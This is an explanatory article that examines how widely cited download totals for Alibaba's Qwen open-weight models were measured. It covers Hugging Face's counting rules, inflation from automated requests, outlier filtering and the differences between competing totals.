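# Qwen's Share of Open AI Model Downloads

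## Qwen, open-weight models and the April 2026 report

Qwen is a family of AI models from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Anyone can download many of them for free and run them on their own computer. In "The ATOM Report", released on 8 April 2026 and revised on 25 May, researchers Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand studied who builds downloadable language models and tried to measure how widely the models spread. They counted 942.1 million downloads of Qwen models up to late March 2026. In February alone they counted 153.6 million, more than double the combined total for eight other leading developers.

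The South China Morning Post published the figures and other outlets repeated them, often adding that Qwen had over half of all open-model downloads. MENA Startup Digest's *Alibaba’s Open-Source AI Qwen Surges Past Meta And OpenAI* gave the share as "over 50% of all open-source model downloads globally" and credited Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter. The investor site Parameter cited the downloads in a story about Alibaba's share price, reasoning that free models bring customers to the company's paid cloud services.

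### Models, weights and what "open" covers

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting the next token and adding it to the end. A token is a word or part of one, typically three or four characters of English according to Qwen's *Key Concepts*, a guide from the Alibaba team that builds the Qwen models. The model's predictions depend on its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers the developer adjusts during training on a very large body of text to make the predictions better. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, so a "7B" model has seven billion.

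Downloading a model mostly means copying a file of these numbers. The software that runs them is free and fairly standard. Someone with the file and a powerful enough computer can use the model offline, train it further or build a product on it, and the developer has no practical way to take the copy back. The computer needed depends on the parameter count, ranging from a phone for the smallest models to a server full of specialised chips for the largest.

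A model is open-weight if anyone can download its parameters and run them. A closed model's parameters stay on the developer's machines, and customers pay to use the model over the internet. Alibaba makes both kinds. Its closed model Qwen4-Max costs developers $1.50 per million tokens they send and $4.50 per million it returns, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). Download counts don't include closed models such as Qwen4-Max and those behind ChatGPT and Claude, however many people use them.

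"Open-source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", although journalists and Alibaba use it freely for Qwen. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, describes a gradient from fully closed models to ones anyone can download under various licences. Many people argue that true open-source AI also requires publishing the training data and training code, and few developers go that far. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026), a non-profit laboratory in the United States, does publish its data. Alibaba publishes Qwen's weights but not its training data, so "open-weight" is the accurate term for Qwen.

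Open-weight models can still come with conditions. The first Qwen licence allowed free commercial use only by organisations with fewer than 100 million monthly users. Qwen3, from 2025, came under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone modify the model and sell the result. More recently, Alibaba has said it wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* (August 2026).

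### One model, several versions

Developers usually release a model in more than one version, often from different stages of training. A base model has only learned to continue text. It writes fluently but may need more training, or worked examples in its input, before it follows requests reliably. Researchers and companies mostly use it as a starting point for further development. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on examples of requests and good responses, so it can hold a conversation or summarise a document when asked.

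Qwen's model names encode most of this. Under the scheme in Qwen's *核心概念*, the Chinese edition of the same guide, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. The "A3B" marks it as a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some sections of the network run at each step. It needs enough memory for all 30 billion parameters but does roughly as much computation as a much smaller model. A model without an "A" figure is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. "Instruct" means the model is instruction-tuned, and "2507" stands for July 2025. Other labels in the Qwen3 series are "Base", and "Thinking" for models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

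Quantized versions of a model are compressed by rounding its parameters, which commonly take up 16 bits each, to 8 or 4 bits. This saves memory but loses some accuracy. For the small Qwen-1.8B, Mintlify's *Base Pretrained Models* lists 4.23 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits, 3.48 at 8 bits and 2.91 at 4 bits. Speed also rose, from about 54 to 71 tokens a second on the same chip. Going from 16 to 4 bits saves well under three quarters of the memory because the program also needs working space and quantization usually leaves parts of a model at their original precision.

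This affects download figures because versions often sit in separate repositories with separate counts. A model family is everything that one developer releases under one name, in every size and version. Qwen's is unusually large. In August 2026, Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that it included more than 460 open models. By the same count, outside developers had made over 300,000 derivatives, which are new models made by modifying a Qwen model, for instance through further training.

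### The Qwen releases

Alibaba introduced a chatbot called Tongyi Qianwen in April 2023. That August it released its first downloadable weights, for Qwen-7B and a conversational version, Qwen-7B-Chat, which TechNode (2023) described as miniature versions of the original. In December the company added models with 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. By then it had recorded about 1.5 million downloads, according to *Alibaba Cloud Makes More LLMs Available to Support Open-Source Community*, a notice on Alibaba's own news site, Alizila. Lambert and Brand's total for a little over two years later is about 600 times as large, though the two counts do not cover the same platforms.

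New generations then came about twice a year. The exact dates in the table below come from the Qwen team's list on the code-sharing site GitHub. In September 2024, Alibaba released about 100 open models at once with Qwen2.5, according to a press release reproduced in Börse München's *Alibaba Cloud Unveils New AI Models and Revamped Infrastructure for AI Computing*. The Qwen2.5 language models ranged from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. The Qwen family has also included models for images, audio, programming and mathematics, and a line that specialises in step-by-step reasoning.

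| Generation | First open release | Open-weight language models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | August 2023 | 1.8B, 7B, 14B, 72B |
| Qwen1.5 | 5 February 2024 | nine sizes, 0.5B to 110B |
| Qwen2 | 6 June 2024 | five sizes, 0.5B to 72B |
| Qwen2.5 | 19 September 2024 | seven sizes, 0.5B to 72B |
| Qwen3 | 29 April 2025 | eight sizes, 0.6B to 235B-A22B |
| Qwen3-2507 (update) | July 2025 | 4B, 30B-A3B, 235B-A22B |
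| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | eight models, from under 1B to 397B-A17B |
| Qwen3.6 | April 2026 | includes 35B-A3B |
| Qwen3.7 | none (closed models from May 2026) | none |
| Qwen3.8 | August 2026 | includes 27B and a 2.4-trillion-parameter model |
| Qwen4 | December 2026 | 35B-A3B |

The count of 942.1 million stops in March 2026, so it takes in Qwen3.5 only in its first weeks and nothing below that row.

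All eight Qwen3.5 models handled images as well as text, according to *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks*. Alibaba Cloud, which develops Qwen, followed them in April with the open Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Qwen3.7-Max, however, was closed, "like other top-tier Qwen models since late 2025", according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. In August, Alibaba reversed course and released the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* presents the release as a response to Moonshot AI, a Chinese rival that had announced a still larger open-weight model shortly before.

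Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November with closed weights. Stan contrasted it with earlier Qwen flagships, but Qwen3.8-Max was the only open Max model of the preceding year, so the closure looks more like a return to Alibaba's usual practice. Less than three weeks later, Alibaba released a much smaller relative, Qwen4-35B-A3B, for download under Apache 2.0. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as a model for local use that accepts text, images and video. For most of the past year, Alibaba has charged for its strongest models and given away its small and mid-sized ones, which are also the ones that ordinary hardware can run.

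### Hugging Face and ModelScope

Most of the figures in the debate come from the Hub, a website run by the US-based company Hugging Face. It is the main public site for sharing AI models and the datasets that developers train them on. Each model has its own repository there, with its files, a description and a running count of downloads. Developers of all sizes use the Hub, including Qwen's competitors. In August 2026, Ai2 called it "a central platform for the AI community" when it announced that Hugging Face was roughly tripling Ai2's storage there, to nearly two petabytes.

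Alibaba also has its own platform, ModelScope, which Alibaba Cloud launched in November 2022, before Qwen existed. By the end of June 2025 it had 16 million users, up from one million in April 2023, and held more than 70,000 models, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025). The Qwen team publishes its models on both sites and "strongly" advises users, especially those in mainland China, to download them from ModelScope.

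Lambert and Brand's download totals cover only the Hub, while Alibaba's early figure of 1.5 million combined the two platforms. The Hub also has its own rules for which file requests count as downloads, and those requests may come from people or automated systems.

### Who wrote the report, and why

Lambert was a research scientist at Hugging Face and worked at Google DeepMind and Facebook AI Research before joining Ai2. There he led post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a useful assistant. This summary is from the trade site The New Stack, as quoted by Price (2025) in *Nathan Lambert’s ATOM Project Seeks American Open Source AI Models*. Lambert left Ai2 in June 2026 and looked back on the job in *Farewell Ai2*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects. Brand works with him to track open models for the newsletter.

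ATOM stands for American Truly Open Models. Lambert started the campaign on 4 July 2025 as "The American DeepSeek Project", named after the Chinese developer whose open-weight models had drawn worldwide attention that year. He relaunched it under its present name a month later. The founding statement, in Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, calls for at least one American laboratory that trains open models on 10,000 or more leading-edge chips. By Lambert's count, China already had five laboratories releasing open models at least as good as the best American one.

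Lambert argued that academics and start-ups can only take apart and rebuild the models they can download, so the country that supplies those models gains influence over what people study and which tools they get used to. He wrote that American researchers were already doing much of their work on new reasoning methods with Qwen models, because these performed well at mathematics and code. He also raised worries about hidden backdoors and censored answers in Chinese models, and compared China's cheap releases to the dumping of subsidised exports. The August 2025 statement already used daily download counts for six developers to argue that China was overtaking the United States.

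The 2026 report accompanies that campaign, as Lambert openly says. In Interconnects, he called the campaign's founding statement "arguably a manifesto". A large Qwen lead helps his case for American funding. He also had a more direct stake because Ai2 builds open models that compete with Qwen, and he had told The New Stack that he wanted to do the work at Ai2. But he described the project as a community movement and said he was not raising funds for himself. The report also covers American successes, such as OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, and Hugging Face supplied some of the data.

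The usual check on such figures is weak here, because Alibaba is the party most likely to dispute a figure about Qwen and it benefits from a high one. None of this is a reason to think the numbers are wrong. The report's methodological choices matter more than its authors' motives, especially the selection of the roughly 1,500 language models used to calculate the totals.

The April coverage ran four claims together. They rest on different evidence, and each needs its own test:

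- Qwen models had 942.1 million cumulative downloads by March 2026. This depends on what the Hub counts as a download and on which models went into the sum.
- They had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026. A single month may be unusual, so the months around it matter.
- Qwen accounted for over half of all open-model downloads. A share needs a whole, and "all open models" could mean the tracked language models or everything on the Hub.
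- Qwen's February figure was more than double that of the next eight developers combined. Here it matters which eight they were, and whether "next" means next in rank or next on the authors' list.

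## What Hugging Face counts as a download

All four claims depend on Hugging Face's count of requests for files on the Hub. The count doesn't show how many people made those requests or whether anyone then ran the model.

When software loads Qwen3-8B, it requests the files in the model's repository from the Hugging Face Hub over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. The Hub adds one to the model's download count when it receives a request for config.json, a short text file with the number of layers and other dimensions that the software needs to assemble the model. Requests for the other files, including many gigabytes of weights, normally add nothing.

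Hugging Face measures a model's downloads by counting requests for certain files, such as config.json, which its documentation page *Models Download Stats* calls "query files". Both GET and HEAD requests count. A GET request fetches the file itself, while a HEAD request fetches only information about it, such as its size and version, so that a program can check whether the file has changed. The count can therefore rise without any of the model reaching the user's computer.

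Hugging Face uses one file to count downloads because the number of files varies between models. Developers split the weights of large models into many parts, and some publish the same weights in several formats. If every file counted, a model in 100 parts would gain 100 downloads each time somebody fetched it. Hugging Face's servers count downloads as they send out files, so users' programs don't have to report anything.

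One download may still count as more than one. Hugging Face's Python software requests the latest information about a file before fetching it, according to *Environment variables*, the company's guide to the software's settings. A first download can therefore produce both a HEAD and a GET request for config.json. Taken literally, the published rule would count these as two downloads.

The rule seems to have been stable. Hugging Face had published it by October 2024, and a contributor to the company's forum restated it in June 2026, in the thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026). Lambert and Brand define a download more loosely, as "any HTTP request to the model file hosting endpoint", which would count every part of a large model separately. But they used Hugging Face's own totals and refer readers to its documentation for details, so their figure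 of 942.1 million presumably follows the narrower rule.

### Exceptions to the config.json rule

By default, the Hub counts downloads of config.json and a few similar files, such as config.yaml. But the Hub works with dozens of libraries, as Hugging Face's *Libraries* explains, and each of these software packages for building and running models can have its own counting rule. For a library called NeMo, the Hub counts every file whose name ends in ".nemo". For others, it may look for a file of weights or for the settings of an adapter, a small add-on that changes how a model behaves. The code for these rules is public, and anyone can propose a rule for a new library.

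Hugging Face has a separate rule for GGUF, a format popular with people who run models on their own computers. It counts every GGUF file that someone requests, because each file is self-contained and works with many different programs. A repository often offers the same model at several levels of quantization, with a separate file for each. Most people download only the file that suits their machine, which counts as one download, but copying a whole repository of ten GGUF files counts as ten. Hugging Face acknowledges this double counting but considers it uncommon.

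The rules can also miss downloads. In *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, another forum thread, a publisher reported that two models had shown zero downloads for months, although both repositories contained config.json. After emailing Hugging Face, the publisher removed a "colpali" tag and the count appeared. The tag had probably placed the models under a different library's rule. In *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a second publisher could get downloads counted only by adding a dummy config.yaml. Such faults matter mostly for obscure models, since people would probably notice a zero beside a popular Qwen or Llama model.

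Some publishers have automated the workaround. Software Mansion's function *triggerHuggingFaceDownloadCounter()* raises the count when a program fetches a file from one of the company's own repositories. This may well be a fair way to record downloads that the Hub would otherwise miss, but it also shows that a program can easily add to the count.

### A test suite and a million users

Two invented cases show how far the count can drift from use.

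In the first case, a software team runs automated tests whenever a programmer changes the code. Each test starts on a blank temporary machine and loads a small model from the Hub to check that the product still works. Nobody reads the model's output. The team runs 200 tests a day, so if each adds one download, the total is 6,000 in a 30-day month and 73,000 in a year.

In the second, a company downloads a large model once, copies it to its own servers and uses it to build a customer-service product that attracts a million users. If the company never returns to the Hub for the model, Hugging Face counts only one download.

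At 200 requests a day each, about 27,000 test suites could have generated all of Qwen's 153.6 million downloads for February 2026. That is a plausible number of software projects, so the downloads could have come from fewer than one million users. The true amount of automated traffic isn't public, so the calculation can't show that this happened.

### Requests that inflate the count

Lambert and Brand acknowledge that automated tests, bots and repeated requests inflate download totals, especially for small models. A programmer checking only whether software works will usually choose the smallest model that will do. They add that in tests, a small model with a new architecture may stand in for every other model with that architecture.

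Repeat requests also come from ordinary computers. Hugging Face's software keeps a local copy, or cache, of the files it downloads. Unless the user has switched to offline mode, Hugging Face says, the download function still contacts the Hub to check for a newer version, even when the cached copy is current. If the file is config.json, that check falls under the counting rule, so a researcher who restarts the same program 20 times could add 20 downloads while transferring the weights once. A participant in the thread about the zero counts wrote that caching stops further counting, but Hugging Face's description suggests otherwise.

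A software update may have reduced this effect. Hugging Face's *Sandboxes, faster downloads, and a rebuilt CLI* describes version 1.22.0 of the company's Python software, released in July 2026. When a program requests a full copy of a repository it already has, the updated software makes a single call to identify the repository's current version. Earlier releases sent a separate request about each file. Hugging Face presented the change as a way to speed up downloads, but it could also lower the counts, because the program no longer needs to ask about config.json. Lambert and Brand's March total predates the update, so it would not be entirely comparable with a total from late 2026.

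Some repeated downloads reflect real use. In *Download count for a model deployed as a serverless endpoint*, a programmer wondered why a niche model had about 1,600 downloads in a month. The model was running on a serverless cloud service, which starts machines when requests arrive and shuts them down when they are idle. In this set-up, every start downloaded the model from the Hub again. The count reflected activity unevenly, since a much busier service that never shut down could need only one download.

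Hugging Face's own systems have also raised download counts. In an early forum thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, the user jodiak asked why a private model had about 11 downloads when nobody had used it. The reply was that Hugging Face's hosted service for trying out models raised the counter just as any other program did, and that the company would see whether it could exclude those requests. Some people also download a model repeatedly to make it look more popular, according to the website AI World.

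Other software sites have similar problems. npm is the main public collection of JavaScript packages, and its *numeric precision matters* describes the site's download statistics as "naïve by design". The totals included downloads by automated build servers, mirror sites and robots that download every package for analysis. But npm counted only responses that delivered a package. The Hub's rule is looser because it counts HEAD requests, which deliver no file.

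Hugging Face counts all the files that one IP address fetches from a dataset within five minutes as one download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. Its rule for models has no such time window, so two requests for a model's config.json a minute apart count as two downloads.

### Use that the counter misses

Large organisations often keep models on their own servers. They can also redirect their programmers' requests to a storage system such as JFrog's Artifactory. Changing one setting makes Hugging Face's software contact Artifactory instead of the public Hub. Once Artifactory has a copy of a model, hundreds of employees can load it without adding to the public count.

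Lambert and Brand point out that cloud companies may keep copies of popular models too. A customer who uses Qwen through one of these companies has no reason to download it. Neither does someone using an app built on Qwen, who may not know which model the app uses.

Copies on the Hub itself cause another gap. Hugging Face counts downloads separately for each repository, so downloading a GGUF version of a Qwen model from another account raises that account's count, not Qwen's. AI World lists Bartowski and the MLX community among the creators of heavily adopted models on the Hub. Both are known for converting other developers' models to run well on personal computers.

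Much of the use that Hugging Face doesn't count is probably in China. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, based on data from October 2025, describes the Hub as inaccessible there. Some organisations may get around the restriction, but others can get Qwen from Alibaba's ModelScope, whose downloads aren't included in the Hub's totals.

### Which errors favour Qwen

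Many of these errors affect all model families. The HEAD rule, repeated version checks and companies' private copies work the same way for Llama as for Qwen. Model size matters more. Lambert and Brand write that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. They attribute this partly to lower running costs, which lead to wider use, and partly to automated testing, which adds downloads without reflecting wider use.

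Qwen offers many small models, so it benefits from both. Undercounting probably also helps it, at least relative to developers that focus on very large models, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Few people have the hardware to run those models themselves, so users are more likely to access them through a cloud service, where one stored copy can serve many customers.

At least one widely used program requests a Qwen model by default. vLLM, which runs models on servers, loads Qwen3-0.6B if the user doesn't choose a model. A person checking a new installation might do this once, while an automated test might do it thousands of times. Lambert and Brand put Qwen3-0.6B at 108 million downloads by 23 May 2026, the highest figure for any model with under a billion parameters. It isn't known how many of those came through vLLM. Qwen3-0.6B is a sensible default because it is small and free, and Qwen's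 popularity may also have influenced the choice, but the setting generates further downloads whatever the reason for it.

The number of Qwen models probably matters less. A bot that requested config.json from every repository on the Hub would add more than 460 downloads to the Qwen family, based on Alibaba's count of its open models, and only five to a developer with five models. But 100 such sweeps a day would add only about 1.4 million downloads a month to Qwen's total, under 1% of its February figure.

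The gap in China has the opposite effect if Chinese users favour Chinese models, because the Hub's totals then understate Qwen's lead over American families such as Llama. They would also understate DeepSeek's use, so this does little to settle how Qwen compares with its Chinese rivals.

It's unclear how these effects add up. Lambert and Brand argue that the other usage data they examined correlate strongly with downloads and show the same trends. Hugging Face's *HF Data for Research* is somewhat more cautious. It recommends download counts for studying trends over time and for relative comparisons, but warns that they are less reliable for absolute comparisons or fine-grained rankings. By that standard, the claim that Qwen is well ahead of Llama is more reliable than the figure of 942.1 million. Qwen's total was about twice Llama's, so reversing the order would take a large error that affected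 mainly Qwen's count.

### Unique downloaders

Counting distinct downloaders would remove much of the repetition. Hugging Face has the records to do this, but the public counter doesn't show that number. A reply in *How to track dataset downloads over time?* explains that outsiders can retrieve only two totals for a model, for the last 30 days and for all time. Anyone who wants a longer history has to record the totals regularly.

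Organisations on paid plans can see daily downloads for their own repositories, but the counts are "not deduplicated by user", according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*. If one person's computer makes 50 counted requests, the publisher sees 50 downloads.

For an extra fee, organisations on the Enterprise Plus plan can get a log of individual requests. Each entry lists the time, country, requesting software and request type (GET or HEAD), along with an anonymous code for the user's account, or for the IP address if the user wasn't logged in. A publisher could use this log to discard HEAD requests, pick out likely test systems and estimate how many different users remain.

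Alibaba could in principle do that for Qwen but not for Llama or DeepSeek, because the logs cover only an organisation's own repositories. A fair comparison needs Hugging Face data covering all developers, which at least one research team has used to study deduplicated downloads.

Even a count of unique downloaders wouldn't be quite the same as a count of people. In *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, a March 2026 post for Hugging Face's research-data group, yjernite lists several complications, including VPNs and virtual machines whose internet addresses change. One company's temporary cloud machines could look like hundreds of downloaders, while an office whose staff share an address could look like one. yjernite discourages searching for a "true download count" and advises researchers to treat the published numbers as noisy and account for the variation in their results.

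### When the all-time counts fell

In June 2026 a user who had been recording the Hub's all-time download counts every day noticed that some were going down. An all-time count should never fall, unlike the 30-day count, which can fall when a busy day drops out of the period.

| Model | All-time downloads, 8 June 2026 | All-time downloads, 13 June 2026 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 19,704,972 | 18,001,904 | −8.6% |
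| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 11,183,510 | 10,782,371 | −3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6,692,783 | 5,999,035 | −10.4% |

In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user reported that Qwen3.5-4B's all-time download count fell by 1.7 million in five days and asked Hugging Face for an explanation. If people were still downloading the model, more than 1.7 million downloads must have been removed, since new downloads would have offset part of the fall.

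Another participant suggested possible causes, including the removal of bot traffic, a change in the counting rules and a fault in the statistics system. A Hugging Face employee, Wauplin, replied that it was a "known issue" and that the team was working on it. The company doesn't appear to have announced a cause or a fix since then.

If the fall came from Hugging Face removing bot traffic, the earlier totals were too high, but if the system was losing valid records, the later ones were too low. Lambert and Brand had put Qwen3.5-4B at 6.3 million downloads 60 days after its release, so its count had roughly tripled in the seven weeks or less before the fall. That pattern would fit either a burst of automated requests that Hugging Face later removed or rapid growth followed by a technical fault.

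The decreases also affect monthly download figures. Lambert and Brand's figures from August 2025 onward come from the change in all-time totals over each month. If Hugging Face removes old downloads from a total, the loss appears in the month of the correction, even if the original requests came much earlier. The participant who suggested the possible causes advised people who track the Hub to record such falls as revisions, not as negative downloads.

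Lambert and Brand's March totals predate the June decreases, which affected a DeepSeek model as well as Qwen models. If every Qwen model's count were corrected by the same percentage as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, the family's total would fall from 942.1 million downloads to about 844 million.

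## The cumulative totals of 942 million, 2 billion and 3 billion

By August 2026 the press was quoting Qwen download totals of 942.1 million, about 2 billion and over 3 billion. They differ partly because downloads grew, but also because they cover different models, periods and platforms. The data behind the smallest total were also statistically cleaned.

### The models behind the 942.1 million

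Lambert and Brand counted downloads only for the models on a public list they drew up, not for everything in Alibaba's account on the Hub. The list has about 1,500 models from many developers. A model qualifies if it takes in text, produces text and is a "prominent" release since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. It may also accept images, so their rankings include Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, which answers questions about pictures.

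Deciding which models are "prominent" is a judgement, as is deciding which are "meaningful", the word Lambert used for the Qwen models he counted in Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. That choice probably has little effect on Qwen's total, because obscure models add so few downloads. According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, 1.5% of the Hub's repositories account for 99.2% of its downloads.

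Excluding whole types of model matters more. Lambert and Brand left out image generators and embedding models. Embedding models turn a passage of text into a list of numbers so that a search program can find passages with a similar meaning. Alibaba publishes Qwen models of both kinds. Lambert and Brand wanted to study the development of language models, and they argue that small specialised models can dominate download figures while adding little to technical progress. According to theCUBE Research, one embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had about 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 942.1 million for all the listed Qwen models combined over more than two years.

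The Qwen total presumably also excludes other companies' derivatives, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had 24.7 million downloads by 23 May 2026.

### Filtering out spikes

The Hub doesn't publish past download counts, so for the early years Lambert and Brand relied on private records from Hugging Face. These cover six developers (Alibaba's Qwen team, Meta, Mistral AI, DeepSeek, Google and Microsoft) from November 2023 to 10 July 2025. In early July 2025 Lambert and Brand started running their own program, which records the all-time download count of every public model once a day.

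The private records begin three months after the first Qwen release. This hardly matters, since Qwen had few downloads in 2023.

A bigger problem was that the early records contained large swings that the authors couldn't explain. They dealt with these by looking for outliers in each model's daily downloads, using a rule based on the interquartile range. This is the distance between the first quartile (Q1), which has a quarter of the days below it, and the third quartile (Q3), which has a quarter of the days above it. A day is an outlier if its downloads are

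- above Q3 + 2.5 × (Q3 − Q1), or
- below Q1 − 2.5 × (Q3 − Q1).

Suppose a model's downloads over seven days, in thousands and sorted by size, are 80, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110 and 900. The first quartile is 90, the middle of the three lowest values, and the third is 110, the middle of the three highest. The interquartile range is therefore 20, and 2.5 times that is 50. Any day with more than 160,000 downloads or fewer than 40,000 is an outlier, which includes the day with 900,000.

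Lambert and Brand don't say what they did with such a day. Deleting it would cut the week's total from 1.48 million to 580,000, while reducing it to the upper limit would leave 740,000. Their rule is fairly lenient, since textbooks usually multiply the range by 1.5, which would lower the upper limit here to 140,000.

The filter works on short spikes, such as a bot malfunctioning for a day, but not on steady automated traffic. A test suite that requests a model 200 times every day raises every day's count, and the quartiles with it, so none of its requests stand out. The filter can also remove real interest, because a burst of downloads in the week of a popular release may look like a malfunction.

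### Joining the two records

Lambert and Brand filtered only the older data. From August 2025, they added each month's increase in the unfiltered counts to the filtered total.

Suppose a model's filtered total was 100 million at the end of July, when the Hub's own counter stood at 130 million. If the counter reached 150 million by the end of August, the 20 million increase would be added to the filtered total, making it 120 million. Switching straight to the Hub's counter would have made the total appear to jump by 50 million in one month.

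This keeps the chart smooth, but it may have removed a spike from 2024 while leaving in an identical one from January 2026. Qwen's total rose from 325.4 million in September 2025, when it passed Llama's 323.7 million, to 942.1 million in March 2026. The 616.7 million downloads added in between, about two thirds of the total, were not filtered, so some of Qwen's apparent acceleration could be the kind of noise that the filter removed from earlier years.

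It would take a lot of noise to account for most of it, though, given that the total nearly tripled in six months.

### The date of the total and the first billion

In Lambert and Brand's charts, a month's label refers to the first day of that month, so "Aug 25" means downloads up to 31 July 2025. By that rule, the March 2026 total of 942.1 million covers downloads up to 28 February. But one chart's caption gives the same total alongside figures for American newcomers as of 27 March. If that date also applies to the total, it is four weeks more recent.

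A January announcement helps to choose between the dates. eHangzhou's *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026), published on 13 January, reports that the Qwen team put its downloads on the Hub at 700 million. If the 942.1 million total runs to the end of February, subtracting that month's 153.6 million leaves 788.5 million at the end of January. Reaching that total from 700 million would have taken about 4.9 million downloads a day, which is between Qwen's daily averages for December (2.8 million) and February (5.5 million).

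The end of February is a more likely date than the end of March. If the total dates from the end of March, and Qwen had as many downloads that month as in February, it would have had only about 640 million at the end of January, fewer than the team had already announced. This comparison assumes that the team counted roughly the same models as Lambert and Brand. It may well have done, because eHangzhou compares Qwen's December downloads with those of the same eight developers that Lambert and Brand used.

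Qwen was then 57.9 million downloads short of a billion. It would have made up the difference in about 11 days at February's pace, or 21 days at December's much slower pace. At either pace, it would have passed one billion in March, before the ATOM Report came out on 8 April. Even if the total did run to 27 March, Qwen would have passed a billion on about 7 April at February's pace.

KrASIA's *Qwen tops global open-source models* put Qwen past that mark much earlier, reporting "over one billion downloads" on 22 January and citing Hugging Face. The eHangzhou article had given 700 million only nine days before. Reaching a billion by then would have required 33 million downloads a day, six times February's rate, so the two figures almost certainly count different things. KrASIA also reported more than 200,000 Qwen derivatives, whereas Hugging Face found only 151,448 on the Hub seven months later.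 Both KrASIA figures probably came from a wider count by Alibaba.

### A check against individual models

Lambert and Brand's appendix ranks the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes, as of 23 May 2026. Fifteen of the models with fewer than 10 billion parameters are Qwen's:

| Size class | Qwen models in the top ten | Their combined downloads |
|---|---:|---:|
| Under 1B | 4 | 185.9 million |
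| 1–5B | 7 | 681.4 million |
| 7–9B | 4 | 291.6 million |
| Total | 15 | 1,158.9 million |

These 15 models alone had about 1.16 billion downloads, so on these counts Qwen had passed a billion by late May. If the whole family had kept up February's pace for the 84 days after February, it would have reached about 1.4 billion, which is consistent with the total for the 15 models.

Adding the twelve larger Qwen models in the other four rankings brings the sum to 1,317 million. That would leave only about 86 million downloads for every other Qwen model on the list, including most of the new Qwen3.5 series. Two of those, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, had almost 31 million between them on 8 June.

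Downloads may have sped up after February. The rankings may also use the Hub's raw counts, including old spikes that the authors had filtered out of the 942.1 million. The ranking figures are described as a snapshot from a single day, which suggests raw counts, but whether they were filtered is not stated.

Another pair of figures points the same way. Lambert and Brand put the downloads of all their tracked models at 2.04 billion in one place and "over 3 billion" in another, for what seems to be the same period. The larger number could be the total before filtering, although they don't explain the difference. If it is, the Hub's own counters for the listed Qwen models probably added up to well over 942.1 million at the end of February. (This "over 3 billion" covers every developer on the list and has nothing to do with Alibaba's later claim for Qwen.)

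### Hugging Face's two billion

Hugging Face published its own count on 14 August 2026 in a report called *State of Open Models*. It found about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads on the Hub in the first seven months of the year, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026). theCUBE Research puts Moonshot AI's downloads at roughly 37 million and Qwen's at about 55 times that.

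This total includes only downloads since January 2026, yet it is more than twice the 942.1 million that Lambert and Brand counted from November 2023 onward. The monthly average is 292 million, nearly double their figure for February.

Part of the difference must come from counting more models. The Next Web reported that including every repository would raise Hugging Face's figure by less than 1%, to 2.061 billion. Hugging Face's figure therefore leaves out very few downloads, and probably includes the embedding models that Lambert and Brand excluded. The rest of the difference could come from growth after February, when Alibaba released Qwen3.5, or from spikes in automated traffic.

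Meta's figures differ less. Hugging Face's count works out to about 32 million downloads a month, while Llama averaged 25 million a month in Lambert and Brand's data between September and March. So switching sources can't by itself double a developer's download count, though it could affect Alibaba more than Meta if more of Alibaba's downloads come from models outside the ATOM list.

The seven months also include June, when the Hub's all-time counts for some Qwen models fell. It isn't clear whether Hugging Face used the numbers from before or after those revisions. The total is still the best available figure for comparing developers in 2026, because one organisation counted every developer's downloads on one platform over the same months.

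### Alibaba's three billion

Alibaba's larger figure became public a day after Hugging Face's report. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026), a Bloomberg story in Fortune, put Qwen at more than 3 billion downloads "in the past six months". Other outlets traced the number to a statement Alibaba had emailed to reporters.

News reports disagreed about the period the 3 billion figure covers. *阿里Qwen开源模型半年下载量突破30亿次，登顶全球首位* (钟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT168, gave six months and attributed the figure to an official Alibaba announcement. eWeek described it as 3 billion "cumulative downloads across platforms", with no six-month limit, as did China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). None of these articles quotes Alibaba's own wording on the period.

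The wording may have caused the confusion. Rai wrote that the models had "accumulated" the downloads in six months, and 钟 used 累计, a Chinese word for a running total, in the same way. A later writer could easily take either as a lifetime figure. Alternatively, Alibaba may have announced a lifetime total and somebody mistakenly attached the six months to it.

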